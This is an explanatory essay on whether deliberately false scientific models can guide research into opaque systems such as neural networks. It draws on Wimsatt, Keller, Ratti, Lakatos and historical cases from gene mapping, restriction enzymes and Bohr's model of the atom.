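# Whether explanatory models that are not literally true can guide the investigation of opaque systems

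## Models, opaque systems and the two uses of a model

In the philosophy of science, a model is a simplified description or stand-in that researchers use to explain, predict or investigate something else. Researchers use many models that they know are false. Physicists, for example, describe the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid, though it is a cluster of protons and neutrons. In the liquid-drop model, the nucleus has a surface tension, a notion from the theory of fluids, and an electric charge, a notion from electrodynamics. Physicists use parts of both theories to work out what properties a nucleus has and how it changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* counts the liquid-drop model among those that borrow principles from established theories without following from any of them. Physicists also use the shell model, which represents the nucleus quite differently.

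The practical question is whether a false model can guide research well when researchers do not understand how a system works, and whether the model's success depends on the truth of the theory behind it. Anyone who studies such a system faces this question because they do not have a true model of it.

### Models, targets and idealisations

A model's target is the part of the world it represents. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel has a real car as its target, and matches it in shape but not in material. Even a close copy takes some skill to use. Engineers who measure the water resistance on a 1:100 model of a ship cannot multiply the figure by a hundred to get the resistance on the full-size ship, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear. They have to study that relation before the model is of much use.

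A theory is more general than a model. To work out how a particular pendulum swings from Newton's equation of motion, one must choose a force and make an assumption about where the pendulum's mass lies. The 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes the result as a model that interprets the general law. Disputes about false models mostly concern "theory" in a looser sense, which can be called the theory behind a model: the claims about what the target contains and how it works that led someone to build the model as they did. The liquid-drop model is false because a nucleus is not a liquid, even though there is nothing wrong with the theory of liquids.

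An idealisation is an assumption in a model that the modeller knows to be false of the target and makes on purpose. Elementary mechanics uses many, such as frictionless planes and bodies with all their mass at one point. Philosophers often name this practice after Galileo and contrast it with a milder one, named after Aristotle, in which the modeller only leaves things out. Ignoring the planets' colour in a model of their positions over time adds no falsehood to the model, whereas treating the planets as perfect spheres does. Idealisation also differs from approximation, which describes the real target inexactly. Saying that a wall pendulum has a period of roughly two seconds is an approximation, while reasoning about a pendulum with a weightless string is an idealisation, because that pendulum is imaginary.

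An idealisation departs from the truth on purpose. An eighteenth-century chemist who believed that heat was a fluid was mistaken rather than idealising, and he had no list of the places where his model was false.

According to an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Laymon, an idealisation can teach us about real systems, despite being deliberately false, because it describes a limit that they can approach. For example, the smoother the ice, the closer a puck comes to moving as it would without friction. If behaviour converges in this way, conclusions about the limit carry over to systems near it. Sometimes it doesn't converge, and a system at the limit can behave quite differently from every system short of it. Batterman and Rice, two philosophers who have studied such cases, hold that some distortions cannot be removed from a model without wrecking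 it. The defence that omitted factors such as friction could always be put back therefore applies only to some idealisations.

### Why a neural network is opaque

An opaque system is one whose behaviour researchers can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. Some systems are opaque because researchers cannot access them. Physicists cannot experiment on a black hole, for example, so they have experimented on very cold gases that obey similar equations, and philosophers argue about whether the results can confirm anything about black holes. An artificial neural network is opaque even though researchers can measure every part of it.

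A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. Its parameters stay fixed after training, while the program computes its activations anew for each input. The program first turns the input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives according to its parameters, applies a simple nonlinear rule, and passes the new list to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output. The activations at a given layer can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A direction in this activation space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across many of those numbers at once.

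A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Developers typically make one in two stages. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters in tiny steps so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a very large collection of text. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of document plausibly. In post-training, developers adjust the same parameters further, using sample conversations, ratings of the network's answers and other signals of what they want, until it responds as an assistant would. No one decides what a given parameter is for at either stage.

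An engineer can print out every number in a network and still not understand how it works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the obvious parts of a network (its neurons, its parameters and its attention heads, which move information between positions in a text) often don't match any role that a person could name. Early work on image classifiers had suggested that single neurons might stand for red, or for a vertical edge. In larger networks this came into doubt, and many researchers now suspect that the network represents such properties, or features, as directions spread across many neurons. Good performance doesn't show how a network does a task either, just as a sorted list of names doesn't show which method was used to sort it.

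Researchers can also change a network's activations while it runs. They can ablate a component (switch it off), for instance by setting its activations to zero. They can patch it by replacing its activations with ones recorded while the network processed another input. Or they can steer the network by adding a chosen direction to its activations. They then infer what the component was doing from how the output changes.

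Neuroscientists lack this ability, since they cannot rewind a brain and run it again with one cell silenced. But most of the possible interventions are useless. A large language model has billions of parameters and countless directions in its activation space, so a researcher first needs some idea of what to try. That idea has to come from an explanatory model, whose falsehoods may matter a good deal or not at all, depending on what kind they are.

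### Seven ways in which a model can be false

To call a model false is not very informative. The philosopher of biology Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, an essay first published in 1987, separates seven ways of being false:

1. The model holds only within a narrow range. Early geneticists measured how often pairs of genes on one chromosome separate in inheritance, and found that for close neighbours the figures add up: if the genes A, B and C lie in that order, the figure for A and C is the sum of the other two. Over longer distances the sum comes out too high. The rule is false only when someone stretches it that far.
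2. The model is an idealisation whose conditions nature never meets, although it fits some cases approximately. Ecologists treat the size of a population as a continuous quantity, as if there could be 40.3 rabbits.
3. The model is incomplete. It omits at least one cause that matters, but describes the causes that it does include more or less correctly. The economist George Akerlof's model of the car market accounts for the price gap between new and used cars by the unequal information of buyers and sellers, and disregards everything else that affects the price of a car.
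4. The omissions lead the modeller to misdescribe how the remaining variables interact. A biologist who holds the environment constant in every study of an organism's parts may conclude that the parts work the same way in any environment, when the studies gave the environment no chance to show an effect.
5. The model is wrong-headed altogether, and many of the things it mentions do not exist. The theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, which flows from hot bodies into cold ones, is an example.
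6. The model is purely phenomenological, which in Wimsatt's sense means that its only purpose is to describe or predict observations and that it carries no claim about whether its variables stand for anything real. A forecaster who extends a straight line through past figures has a model of this kind.
7. The model fails to fit the data, and perhaps nobody knows more than that. Mendel's model of inheritance allowed two traits to go together always or to sort independently. In 1906 Bateson, Saunders and Punnett found pairs that went together at a rate in between, and no theory of the time could explain it.

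(Wimsatt attaches examples to only three of the seven. The two from genetics come from a later part of his essay, and the used cars and the caloric are not his at all.)

The list runs roughly from less to more serious, except for the last two entries. Wimsatt thinks that idealised and incomplete models are the most useful, that models with a narrow range or misdescribed interactions sometimes help, and that a wholly mistaken picture or a bare failure to fit the data is of little use. This is because people learn from a model's failures only if they can localise the error, tracing a failed prediction to the particular assumption that caused it. When a real pendulum behaves differently from an ideal one, the physicist has a short list of assumptions to check because she put the false ones in herself, whereas a believer in caloric had no such list. On this basis, Wimsatt describes a dozen uses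 of false models in the search for better ones. He says that a true model would always be preferable but is never available.

He allows that a wholly mistaken model might be useful if people treat it only as a device for describing and predicting observations, but he sees no other way it could be useful. If the caloric theory, or an equally mistaken one, turned out to have guided research through its false picture of what the world contains, his account would be incomplete.

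The kinds of falsehood also overlap. In 1919 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane assumed that chromosomes are infinitely flexible and derived an equation relating the distance between two genes to how often they separate. Geneticists have sometimes treated the equation as an idealisation, with a false premise about a real mechanism, and sometimes as a convenient formula for prediction. The kind of falsehood it involves therefore depends partly on how its user interprets it.

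### Models of and models for

A biologist may want a model to explain something or to suggest what to do next. In *Models Of and Models For*, Keller (2000), a historian and philosopher of science at MIT, called these uses "models of" and "models for". She wanted a way to discuss theory in molecular biology, where theory and experiment had never separated. Her example was a model of gene regulation that Eric Davidson's group at Caltech had developed from its own experiments. A "model of" a phenomenon represents it, and is good to the extent that it explains the phenomenon accurately. A "model for" is valuable because it suggests ways of manipulating things, and it may or may not also be accurate.

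Ratti goes further in *‘Models of’ and ‘Models for’*, arguing that the same model can serve in both ways, depending on what the biologist wants from it. A biologist who treats it as a ‘model of’ asks whether it fully accounts for the phenomenon, while one who treats it as a ‘model for’ looks for its affordances. This is a term from psychology for the properties of an object that suggest how to use it, as the handle of a cup suggests lifting. The gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 is an example. Microbiologists developed a model of bacterial immunity that explained how certain bacteria store fragments of viral DNA and use them to recognise and cut the same virus later. Other biologists, most of whom had no special interest in bacteria, saw in it a way to cut any gene they chose.

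Ratti's main case is older and unfolded slowly, which makes it easier to see who needed what from the model and when. In the 1950s biologists noticed that viruses grown on one strain of bacteria often did badly on another. At first they attributed this to the viruses, which seemed to pick up some ability from their last host. Werner Arber gathered evidence that the bacteria were responsible, and by 1965 his laboratory had a model of how. In this model, a bacterium makes two enzymes. One cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and so chops up the DNA of an invading virus. The same sequence also occurs in the bacterium's own DNA, so the other enzyme puts a chemical tag on those stretches, and the cutting enzyme does not cut tagged stretches.

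Nobody had isolated either enzyme, so Arber's account was what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, which describes how a phenomenon could come about, without evidence that it does come about that way. A how-actually explanation identifies the real parts and shows that they behave as described. Carl Craver, the philosopher whose standards Ratti uses for "models of", regards a complete description of a mechanism as an ideal that no one reaches. He places descriptions on a continuum from the barest sketch to that ideal, and Arber's model was near the sketch end.

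Arber's model required an enzyme that cuts DNA at a specific sequence, but the cutting enzyme he isolated in 1968 did not. Two years later Hamilton Smith and a colleague, who worked on a different bacterium, isolated one that did. Smith then moved on to other research, but he had written to Daniel Nathans about the enzyme. Nathans was looking for a way to study the genetics of a tumour virus called SV40 and was not much interested in how bacteria defend themselves. In 1971 he and a student used the enzyme to cut SV40's DNA into fragments, and the technique gave biologists their first physical map of a virus's DNA. The tagging enzyme was not found until 1972, so Nathans had based a method that laboratories everywhere would adopt on a model that still had a large gap. Arber, Smith and Nathans shared the Nobel Prize in 1978, though Ratti says that Nathans had not, strictly speaking, discovered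 anything.

Ratti concludes that a good "model for" need not be a good "model of". He thinks a how-possibly model even has an advantage, because it is easier to imagine part of a mechanism working elsewhere when the model doesn't tie it to its original setting with a lot of detail. A "model for" must be portable. This requires that someone has identified the part to be moved and that the part is real. The model must also be right about how the parts fit together, so that users know what the part contributes. The part must do the same job in its new surroundings, and people must be able to obtain and control it. Control can be difficult. Arthur Kornberg identified the enzyme that copies DNA in the 1950s, and he and Joshua Lederberg had apparently wondered whether it could make DNA in bulk, but they did not see how. Kary Mullis worked out how in the 1980s, when he developed the polymerase chain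 reaction.

Arber's model of the enzymes was incomplete, and for a while it seemed doubtful, but the part that Nathans borrowed existed. Ratti says explicitly that it had to exist. Nathans could not use the model at all until Smith had the enzyme in hand. The case therefore shows that a person can benefit from a model without caring whether it fully explains the phenomenon it was built to explain, but not that anyone benefited from a falsehood.

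Ratti has a narrow use in mind, which is manipulating systems other than the model's original target. Here, "model for" covers any model that someone uses to decide what to do next, including which experiment to run on the original target. In this wider sense, Smith was already using Arber's model as a "model for". By Ratti's account, he set out to fill the model's gaps, and it gave him a description of the missing enzyme. This wider use also depends less on the model's parts being real. Researchers can't cut DNA with a hypothetical enzyme, but they can look for it and may find something useful even if it doesn't exist.

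A model's heuristic value is its contribution to finding new questions, experiments or better models. The philosopher Mary Hesse explained where some of this value comes from. In the model of a gas as a swarm of billiard balls, molecules share some properties of the balls, such as having mass, and lack others, such as having a colour. For the remaining properties, nobody yet knows whether molecules share them. Hesse called these the neutral analogy, and physicists can investigate each one by experiment. A model with no neutral analogy left would lead to no new questions, however accurate it was. Investigating a property can also be useful whether or not molecules turn out to share it, which is some reason to expect that a model's heuristic value won't always match its accuracy.

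### Discovery, justification and pursuit

Philosophers already had a similar distinction, between the context of discovery and the context of justification. According to Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, Hans Reichenbach coined the terms in 1938 to separate the actual development of scientific theories from their rational reconstruction. The context of discovery covers whatever led someone to a theory, including luck, ambition and bad analogies, while the context of justification covers the evidence for it, arranged as a logical argument. Reichenbach and many after him thought that only justification was the business of philosophy. Karl Popper agreed, and Nickles (2006), in *Heuristic appraisal*, points out the irony that Popper's best-known book is called *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* in English, although Popper himself thought there was no such logic.

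Keller's distinction between "models of" and "models for" does not match well with the distinction between justification and discovery. Discovery and justification concern how people came to a theory and why anyone should believe it. Keller distinguishes two uses of a model, and a model can be used in either way at any time. Nathans, for example, took up the cutting enzyme after Smith had isolated it, when its existence was already about as well justified as such things get.

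The two distinctions also differ over standards. If discovery belongs to psychology, there is no right or wrong way to arrive at a theory. But a "model for" can be bad, either because it leads to experiments that yield nothing or because a part taken from it stops working outside its original setting. Ratti's conditions for portability are meant to identify in advance which models will do better.

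A third category, pursuit, comes closer. In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, which means judging it worth further work. A scientist can have excellent reasons to pursue a theory that she does not believe. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* extends the idea to experiments, which scientists perform because they expect the effort to be fruitful. Asking whether something is worth pursuing is very close to asking whether it is a good "model for". But someone who pursues a theory normally hopes to learn eventually whether to accept it, whereas Nathans got a map of a virus without needing to know whether Arber's account of bacterial defence would ever be complete.

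### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Scientific realism is, roughly, the view that theories aim at a true description of the world and get closer to it over time. Its opponents point out that even the best theories contain idealisations and other false assumptions. They conclude, in Wimsatt's summary, that a theory's success has nothing to do with how accurately it describes the world, or at least that accuracy is not the whole explanation. Most realists could easily accept the weaker conclusion, but the stronger one is startling. People arguing about false models constantly switch between the two, so it helps to set out three separate claims.

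The weakest is that some false models are useful. One good example establishes it, and the liquid drop will do. Hardly anyone denies it.

The next claim is that a model's usefulness does not show that the theory behind it is true. If "show" means "prove", this follows from the existence of useful false models. But usefulness could still be evidence of truth. If models with true theories behind them are useful more often than other models, then finding a model useful should make a person somewhat more confident in its theory, even though some useful models are false.

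The strongest claim is that a model would be just as useful whether or not the theory behind it were true. This does not follow from the other two claims. Some patients recover from an infection without antibiotics, so recovery does not prove that a patient took them. But this does not show that antibiotics make no difference. To learn whether they do, researchers must compare patients who took them with similar patients who did not. Similarly, a list of useful false models, however long, cannot support the strongest claim without a comparison with true models or an explanation of why the false ones succeeded. The claim fails in the one case this section has followed closely, because Nathans would have had nothing to cut with if bacteria had contained no enzyme that cuts at specific sequences.

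The answer may also depend on what "useful" means. A model can fit what people already know, or it can yield novel predictions, which concern things that nobody knew, or nobody used, when building it. It can also give people control over the target, or simply have heuristic value. A model that posits a nonexistent fluid, for example, might suggest an excellent experiment but predict its result very badly.

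## The view that false models lead to truer ones

Wimsatt defends false models as a means of reaching truer ones. Once researchers have localised an error, they can repair the faulty assumption and keep the rest of the model, a process he calls piecemeal engineering. If a model leaves out one cause and treats the others about correctly, the gap between its predictions and the data is a sign of the missing cause, and often a measure of its size. If a model is wrong everywhere, its predictions will also differ from the data, but researchers won't be able to learn anything from the differences.

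Wimsatt holds that truth still matters to a model's usefulness, because the more a model gets right, the more researchers can learn from its remaining errors.

### What people do with false models

The twelve uses on Wimsatt's list overlap, and they sort into about five kinds.

Some false models are starting points for truer ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, describes how Newton began with a single point-like planet orbiting a fixed sun. This broke Newton's own third law, since the planet must pull on the sun as hard as the sun pulls on it, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, which did not yet attract one another. After that he gave the sun and planets a size, made them spin and wobble, and finally let the planets attract one another. In Lakatos's telling, Newton began to look anxiously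 at the facts only after these changes. A simple model can also make it easier to settle a question about a complicated one, if the answer carries over. Or it may suggest the form of an equation, which scientists can fit to data long before they can explain it.

Other models serve as templates. A researcher works out what the model predicts, subtracts this from the data and studies the remainder. Evolutionary biologists do this with neutral models, which deliberately leave out natural selection. David Raup and his colleagues generated family trees in which species arose and died out at random, and the results resembled real family trees in many respects. The resemblances were therefore not evidence that selection among species had shaped the trees, nor were they evidence against selection, which, as Wimsatt points out, might still have caused each individual extinction. Researchers can also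 use the size of the remainder to estimate a quantity that the model omits, or compare rival explanations by checking how well each one works with a given cause removed.

False models can also mark limits. If the truth lies between two false models that are easy to calculate, investigators can narrow their search to the range between them. An old model can later serve as a check on new ones, which should give the same answers in the special conditions where the old one worked.

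The ecologist Richard Levins suggested building several models of the same phenomenon, each with different false assumptions, and looking for results that hold in all of them. He summed up the idea as "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called the shared results robust theorems.

Finally, a false model can serve as a foil that suggests a new explanation or a new test of the preferred model. One of Wimsatt's examples is a species in which several sexes must all meet to breed. Suppose that an animal has a one in two chance of meeting another fertile animal while it can breed. Its chance of finding all the partners it needs is 1 in 4 with two sexes, 1 in 36 with three, and 1 in 512 with four. The model helps explain why no species with more than two such sexes exists.

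### Mapping genes from 1911 to 1920

Wimsatt's main case comes from Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory at Columbia University, where geneticists bred fruit flies and recorded which traits the offspring inherited together. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent. In 1911 Morgan proposed that when a fly makes eggs or sperm, the two members of a pair wind around each other and swap matching segments, which geneticists call crossing over. A crossover is more likely to fall between two genes that lie far apart, so distant genes should separate more often than close ones. The recombination frequency, R, is the share of eggs or sperm that carry two genes in a combination neither parent contributed.

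Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in the laboratory, saw that he could use these frequencies to map the genes. He defined one unit of distance as one per cent of crossing over, according to the National Academies Press' *Alfred Henry Sturtevant*. If A and B recombine with frequency x, and B and C with frequency y, then A and C should recombine with frequency x + y if B lies between them, and with the difference between x and y if it does not. By repeating such comparisons, he could put the genes in order. His 1913 paper, *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*, gave the positions of six genes on one chromosome.

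This additive rule held only for close genes. For genes farther apart, the sum was too large, and the excess grew with the distance. This consistent pattern helped Sturtevant greatly because it pointed to a cause that also became more important with distance, whereas random scatter would have shown only that something was wrong.

The cause was the double crossover. If the chromosomes swap segments twice between A and C, the second swap brings the two genes back together. An observer who tracks only A and C therefore records no crossover, while one who also tracks B, which lies between them, can see that both swaps took place.

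Haldane's equation of 1919, from a paper that his *Selected Genetic Papers* (1990) reprints, puts this reasoning into mathematics. He measured the distance D between two genes by the average number of crossovers in the stretch between them. On a perfectly flexible chromosome, one crossover does not affect the chance of another. The number of crossovers then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events, and the chance of exactly t crossovers is e^(−D) × D^t / t!. An even number leaves the two genes together and an odd number separates them, so R is the sum of the chances of 1, 3, 5 and so on. That sum comes to:

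R = 0.5(1 − e^(−2D))

For small distances R is almost equal to D, which is Sturtevant's rule. For large ones R approaches 0.5 and never passes it.

If two neighbouring stretches each have D = 0.1, then R = 0.5(1 − e^(−0.2)) = 0.0906 for each, and the two frequencies add up to 0.181. The whole stretch has D = 0.2, so its R is 0.5(1 − e^(−0.4)) = 0.165. The sum is too high by 0.016 because an egg or sperm that recombines in both stretches counts once in each but not at all over the whole. The chance of recombining in both is 0.0906 × 0.0906 = 0.0082, and the excess is twice that.

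Real flies did not match this equation either. Haldane compared both rules with Morgan's results for many sets of three genes, and three of his rows show the pattern:

| Genes, in order along the chromosome | R for first pair | R for second pair | Outer pair: additive rule | Outer pair: flexible chromosome | Outer pair: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermilion, sable, bar | 0.101 | 0.138 | 0.239 | 0.211 | 0.239 |
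| White, vermilion, bar | 0.305 | 0.239 | 0.544 | 0.398 | 0.436 |
| White, sable, a lethal gene | 0.412 | 0.236 | 0.648 | 0.454 | 0.460 |

The closest genes follow the additive rule exactly, the most distant ones nearly match the prediction for a flexible chromosome, and those in the middle row fall between the two. Something was suppressing double crossovers, mainly at short range. Between white and sable, where the summed frequency is about 0.41, flies produced 58 per cent of the double crossovers expected from a flexible chromosome. Between vermilion and bar, where the sum is about 0.24, they produced only 21 per cent.

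Sturtevant had noticed in 1913 that close double crossovers were missing. He proposed that a crossover prevents others from occurring near it, an effect geneticists call interference. Haldane thought the chromosome's stiffness could explain it, since a stiff rod cannot bend sharply enough to cross its partner twice in a short space. Wimsatt notes that the frequencies measured by Hermann Muller, another member of Morgan's group, stay additive up to about 23 map units, whereas those of a flexible chromosome would depart noticeably from additivity at about 5. The difference of about 18 units is a rough measure of how far interference reaches, which Haldane's equation leaves out.

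Geneticists had thus used a false model as a template twice. The additive rule revealed double crossovers, and the assumption that crossovers are independent revealed interference. Haldane's equation makes their reasoning exact, but it did not guide them. Sturtevant reasoned about double crossovers without any equation, and Morgan's group either did not know Haldane's or never used it in these years.

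Haldane also used his two false models as limits. A perfectly rigid chromosome would follow the additive rule and a perfectly flexible one would follow his equation, so he drew a curve between them, chosen only to fit the fly data. He said that the curve's formula probably had no theoretical significance. He then tested the curve on data from the Chinese primrose, which he had not used to fit it. From recombination frequencies of 11.6 and 34.0 per cent for two pairs of genes, the curve gave 40.4 per cent for the third pair, and the observed value was 40.6. The additive rule gives 45.6 and the equation for a flexible chromosome gives 37.7. Haldane admitted that so close a match was an accident, but the errors of measurement were too small to explain how far the other two figures were from the observed value.

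Morton, MacLean and Lew (1985), in *Tests of hypotheses on recombination frequencies*, found that data from a mould, the fruit fly and the mouse excluded his equation. Ten years later, *Calculating the Secrets of Life* (National Academies Press, 1995) still presented it, noting that the independence assumption is "not quite right" but adequate for many purposes. Some newer equations include his equation as a special case. Interference has proved hard to capture in any general equation that starts from a mechanism, partly because the mechanism seems to vary from case to case. Tracing an error to an assumption therefore does not settle what should replace that assumption. Geneticists knew by 1913 that crossovers were not independent, but many decades later they were still arguing over what to assume instead.

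Haldane had a third formula, for a chromosome that could not form short loops. If two neighbouring pairs of genes each recombine with a frequency of 0.01, the rigid model gives a frequency of 0.0200 for the outer pair, the loop model 0.0199 and the flexible model 0.0198. Additivity at short range is therefore robust in Levins's sense, and a geneticist can rely on it without knowing how stiff a chromosome is. But all three formulas assume that the genes lie in a line. Their agreement is no evidence for that assumption, because models that share an assumption will agree on its consequences whether or not it is true. Levins's method requires models whose false assumptions are independent, and it is often hard to know whether they are.

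### Castle's objection

In *Are Genes Linear or Non-Linear in Arrangement?* (1919), the geneticist William Castle did not accept that genes were arranged in a line. He doubted that an elaborate organic molecule would have a simple string-like form. He pointed out that the maps of three of the fly's four chromosomes were more than 50 units long, although no two genes recombined more than 50 per cent of the time. He also distrusted double crossovers and interference, which seemed to him to be extra hypotheses that Morgan's group needed to keep the linear model.

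The complaint about the 50 units rested on a misunderstanding, because Morgan's group did not equate distance with recombination frequency. In *Evolution and Genetics* (1925), Morgan defined the distance between two genes as their crossover value corrected for double crossing over, and a corrected value can exceed 50. The complaint about extra hypotheses was more serious, and Castle offered an alternative. He cut pieces of wire to lengths proportional to the observed frequencies and joined them together. Where the frequency for A and C was less than the sum of the other two, the wires formed a triangle, and many triangles together made a three-dimensional structure. He claimed that this structure fitted the data without assuming double crossovers or interference.

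Muller tested Castle's model in 1920 with six genes. He chose genes close enough to their neighbours for double crossovers to be negligible, but far enough apart for recombination to be measured well. Following Castle's method, he built the figure from the recombination frequencies of neighbours and of genes two places apart. The distance between the two end genes in the figure was 49.3, but the observed recombination frequency between them was 41.6. Bending the figure to correct this distance made the shorter ones too short. Wimsatt reports that Castle's own model had contained some bent wires, each of which was a wrong prediction. Morgan, Sturtevant and Bridges (1920) gave a related answer in *The evidence for the linear order of the genes*, that Castle had ignored their work building up the whole chromosome from distances so short that no double crossovers appeared.

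Interference turned out to be useful to the people who had proposed it. If two crossovers hardly ever occur close together, the crossover frequency between neighbouring genes needs no correction for double crossovers, and the map can be built from these frequencies. In 1934, Theophilus Painter drew attention to giant chromosomes in the fly's salivary glands, with bands visible under a microscope. The genes lay in the order that the maps gave, which further supported the maps. Their spacing differed because crossovers are more frequent in some places than in others, a possibility that Sturtevant had mentioned in 1913.

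Wimsatt takes the episode as evidence that it is better to propose a mechanism than to stay as close as possible to the data. Castle had tried to avoid commitments about what happens inside a cell, so when his structure failed he could repair only the shape of the wires. Morgan's group could ask whether chromosomes were stiff, whether they broke more easily in some places, and whether they crossed more than once. The case illustrates why a model with false parts can be more instructive than one with hardly any parts, although a single dispute cannot establish a general rule and Castle's model was poor by any standard. In 1979 the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein defended a purely descriptive mapping equation because its lack of precision made it "practically invulnerable to disproof", but Wimsatt does not count that as an advantage.

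### Repair or progress

Castle's suspicion of extra hypotheses applies beyond genetics. Anyone can protect a favourite idea by adding a new assumption each time it fails. Lakatos used to tell his students about an imaginary planet that strays from its Newtonian path. The astronomer in the story never questions Newton's theory. He first attributes the deviation to an unseen second planet. When telescopes do not find it, he says that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and when a satellite finds no cloud, he says that the satellite's instruments are unreliable.

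Lakatos did not think this behaviour was irrational in itself. He proposed that philosophers should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core, which its members have decided not to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions they are willing to change. Each change should allow the programme to predict something new. If it does, and at least some of the predictions come true now and then, the programme is progressive. If the changes only accommodate past failures, it is degenerating. The astronomer's second planet is acceptable because its predicted position can be checked with a telescope. Declaring that all bodies obey Newton's laws apart from seventeen exceptions would also remove the conflict, but the theory would then predict less than before.

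False models fit naturally into such a programme. Lakatos even defined a model as a set of conditions that researchers know they will have to replace, and more or less know how to replace. Newton, for example, did not need astronomical observations to know that the sun moves.

One of Lakatos's examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and an atom gives off light when an electron jumps from one orbit to another. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, a circling electron should give off light continuously and the atom should collapse. Bohr knew this but continued with the model anyway. Lakatos warned readers to be very skeptical of some statements in his sketch of this history, but historians of physics have since described the part relevant here in more detail.

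Astronomers had attributed a series of lines in the light of the star Zeta Puppis to hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had each lost one of their two electrons. In his formula, the frequency of the light depends on the square of the charge on the nucleus. Helium has twice hydrogen's charge, so each frequency should be four times that of the corresponding hydrogen line. If Bohr was right, the lines would appear in a tube of pure helium, and *Early Atomic Models* (2012) recounts that Evan Evans, a colleague in Manchester, soon reported them there. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler, who had produced the lines in a mixture of hydrogen and helium, still objected. *The isotope effect* (2011) explains that his measurements were very close to Bohr's values but did not match them exactly.

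Bohr found the error in an idealisation. He had calculated as if the nucleus were infinitely heavy and never moved, as Newton had at first done with the sun. *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024) sets out his correction, which replaces the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. Because the helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's, the correction is smaller for helium, and the ratio of the frequencies rises from exactly 4 to about 4.0016, which removed the discrepancies.

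Bohr's correction repaired the model and also led to new results. In 1914 Fowler used the corrected expression to calculate how many times heavier the hydrogen nucleus is than the electron. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013) gives his result as 1836, with an uncertainty of 12.8, and the modern figure is also 1836. The simple model's small error had made it possible to measure something the model left out. Bohr also realised that if the mass of the nucleus affects the light, two forms of an element that differ only in that mass should have slightly different spectral lines. He worked out the shift for a still undiscovered form of hydrogen three times as heavy as usual. In 1932 Harold Urey and two colleagues used spectroscopy to detect a form twice as heavy.

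By Lakatos's standard this was progress, since the correction yielded predictions that Bohr had not designed it to fit. It was also an easy case, because Bohr had introduced the false assumption himself and ordinary mechanics already contained the formula for removing it. The correction did not change the model's orbits, which physicists later gave up.

Morgan's group passes the same test, although less spectacularly. Double crossovers explained why the additive rule failed, and they also had the new implication that two genes far enough apart on one chromosome should look as unconnected as genes on different chromosomes. The group also inferred from changes in recombination frequencies alone that pieces of some chromosomes had been reversed, moved or lost, years before anyone could see this in the salivary glands. Castle was right that the group had added hypotheses to save the linear model,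 but those hypotheses implied more than the results they were added to explain.

Lakatos's test is more useful to historians than to people in the middle of a research programme. He required new predictions to succeed only "every now and then" and accepted that a long run of failures might come first, so a programme that looks degenerate this year may be about to recover. He also said that a successful prediction shows only a programme's heuristic power, so even a clear pass does not establish that its hard core is true.

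### Which assumption is to blame?

All of this depends on finding the faulty assumption, but according to a well-known argument that goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, no experiment can do so. A prediction always follows from the model together with assumptions about the instruments, the sample and everything the researcher has taken to be irrelevant. If the prediction fails, logic implies that at least one of these is false, but not which, so a researcher who wants to keep one of them can always blame another.

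Wimsatt calls the view that theories can only fail as wholes mythology. Electrical engineers find the fault in an integrated circuit, mechanics find the broken part in a car and pathologists find the diseased organ. He argues that neither science nor technology would be possible if we could not trace the failures of theories and machines to their parts.

This does not refute the logical point, since Duhem and Quine could agree that mechanics repair cars. When a car will not start, a mechanic tries another battery rather than deducing from the failure alone that the old one is flat. Wimsatt needs only the more modest claim that researchers can often get further evidence of this kind, and his genetic case supports it. Sturtevant and his colleagues could count double crossovers by tracking a gene in the middle, instead of inferring them from the shortfall alone. This let them test one assumption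 separately from the rest.

Haldane's paper contains a still better example. Some geneticists rejected Morgan's chromosome theory in favor of the reduplication theory, which held that certain combinations of traits are common because the germ cells that carry them multiply more than others. Trow, one of its supporters, had derived from it the same formula that follows from a perfectly flexible chromosome. Haldane compared the formula with 36 sets of three genes. If it were correct, about half of the observed values should have been above it and half below, but he counted 32.5 above and 3.5 below, with one tie split between the two. Both theories had led to the same false prediction. Supporters of the chromosome theory could blame the assumption of perfect flexibility, which was odd for any physical object, but the reduplication theory had no assumption that was obviously at fault. Haldane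 concluded only that the chromosome theory was the more probable of the two until its rivals found an equally plausible explanation of the error.

Errors are harder to trace when they come from an assumption nobody has stated. In 1815 the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's came out at about 35.5. Prout's followers reasonably blamed impure samples and spent decades improving the methods of purification. They corrected many other weights, but chlorine's did not change. The mistake was the unstated assumption that chemists can separate any two pure elements by chemical means. Natural chlorine is a mixture of two forms with different weights and the same chemical behaviour. Ernest Rutherford's school worked this out only after 1910, while researching something else. Frederick Soddy, who took part in that work,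 compared the earlier precise measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some empty.

Lakatos concludes, with hindsight, that there was never a rational reason to abandon Prout's programme. That conclusion was harder to reach in 1860, when the chemist Jean Stas decided, after very careful measurements of atomic weights, that the idea had no foundation.

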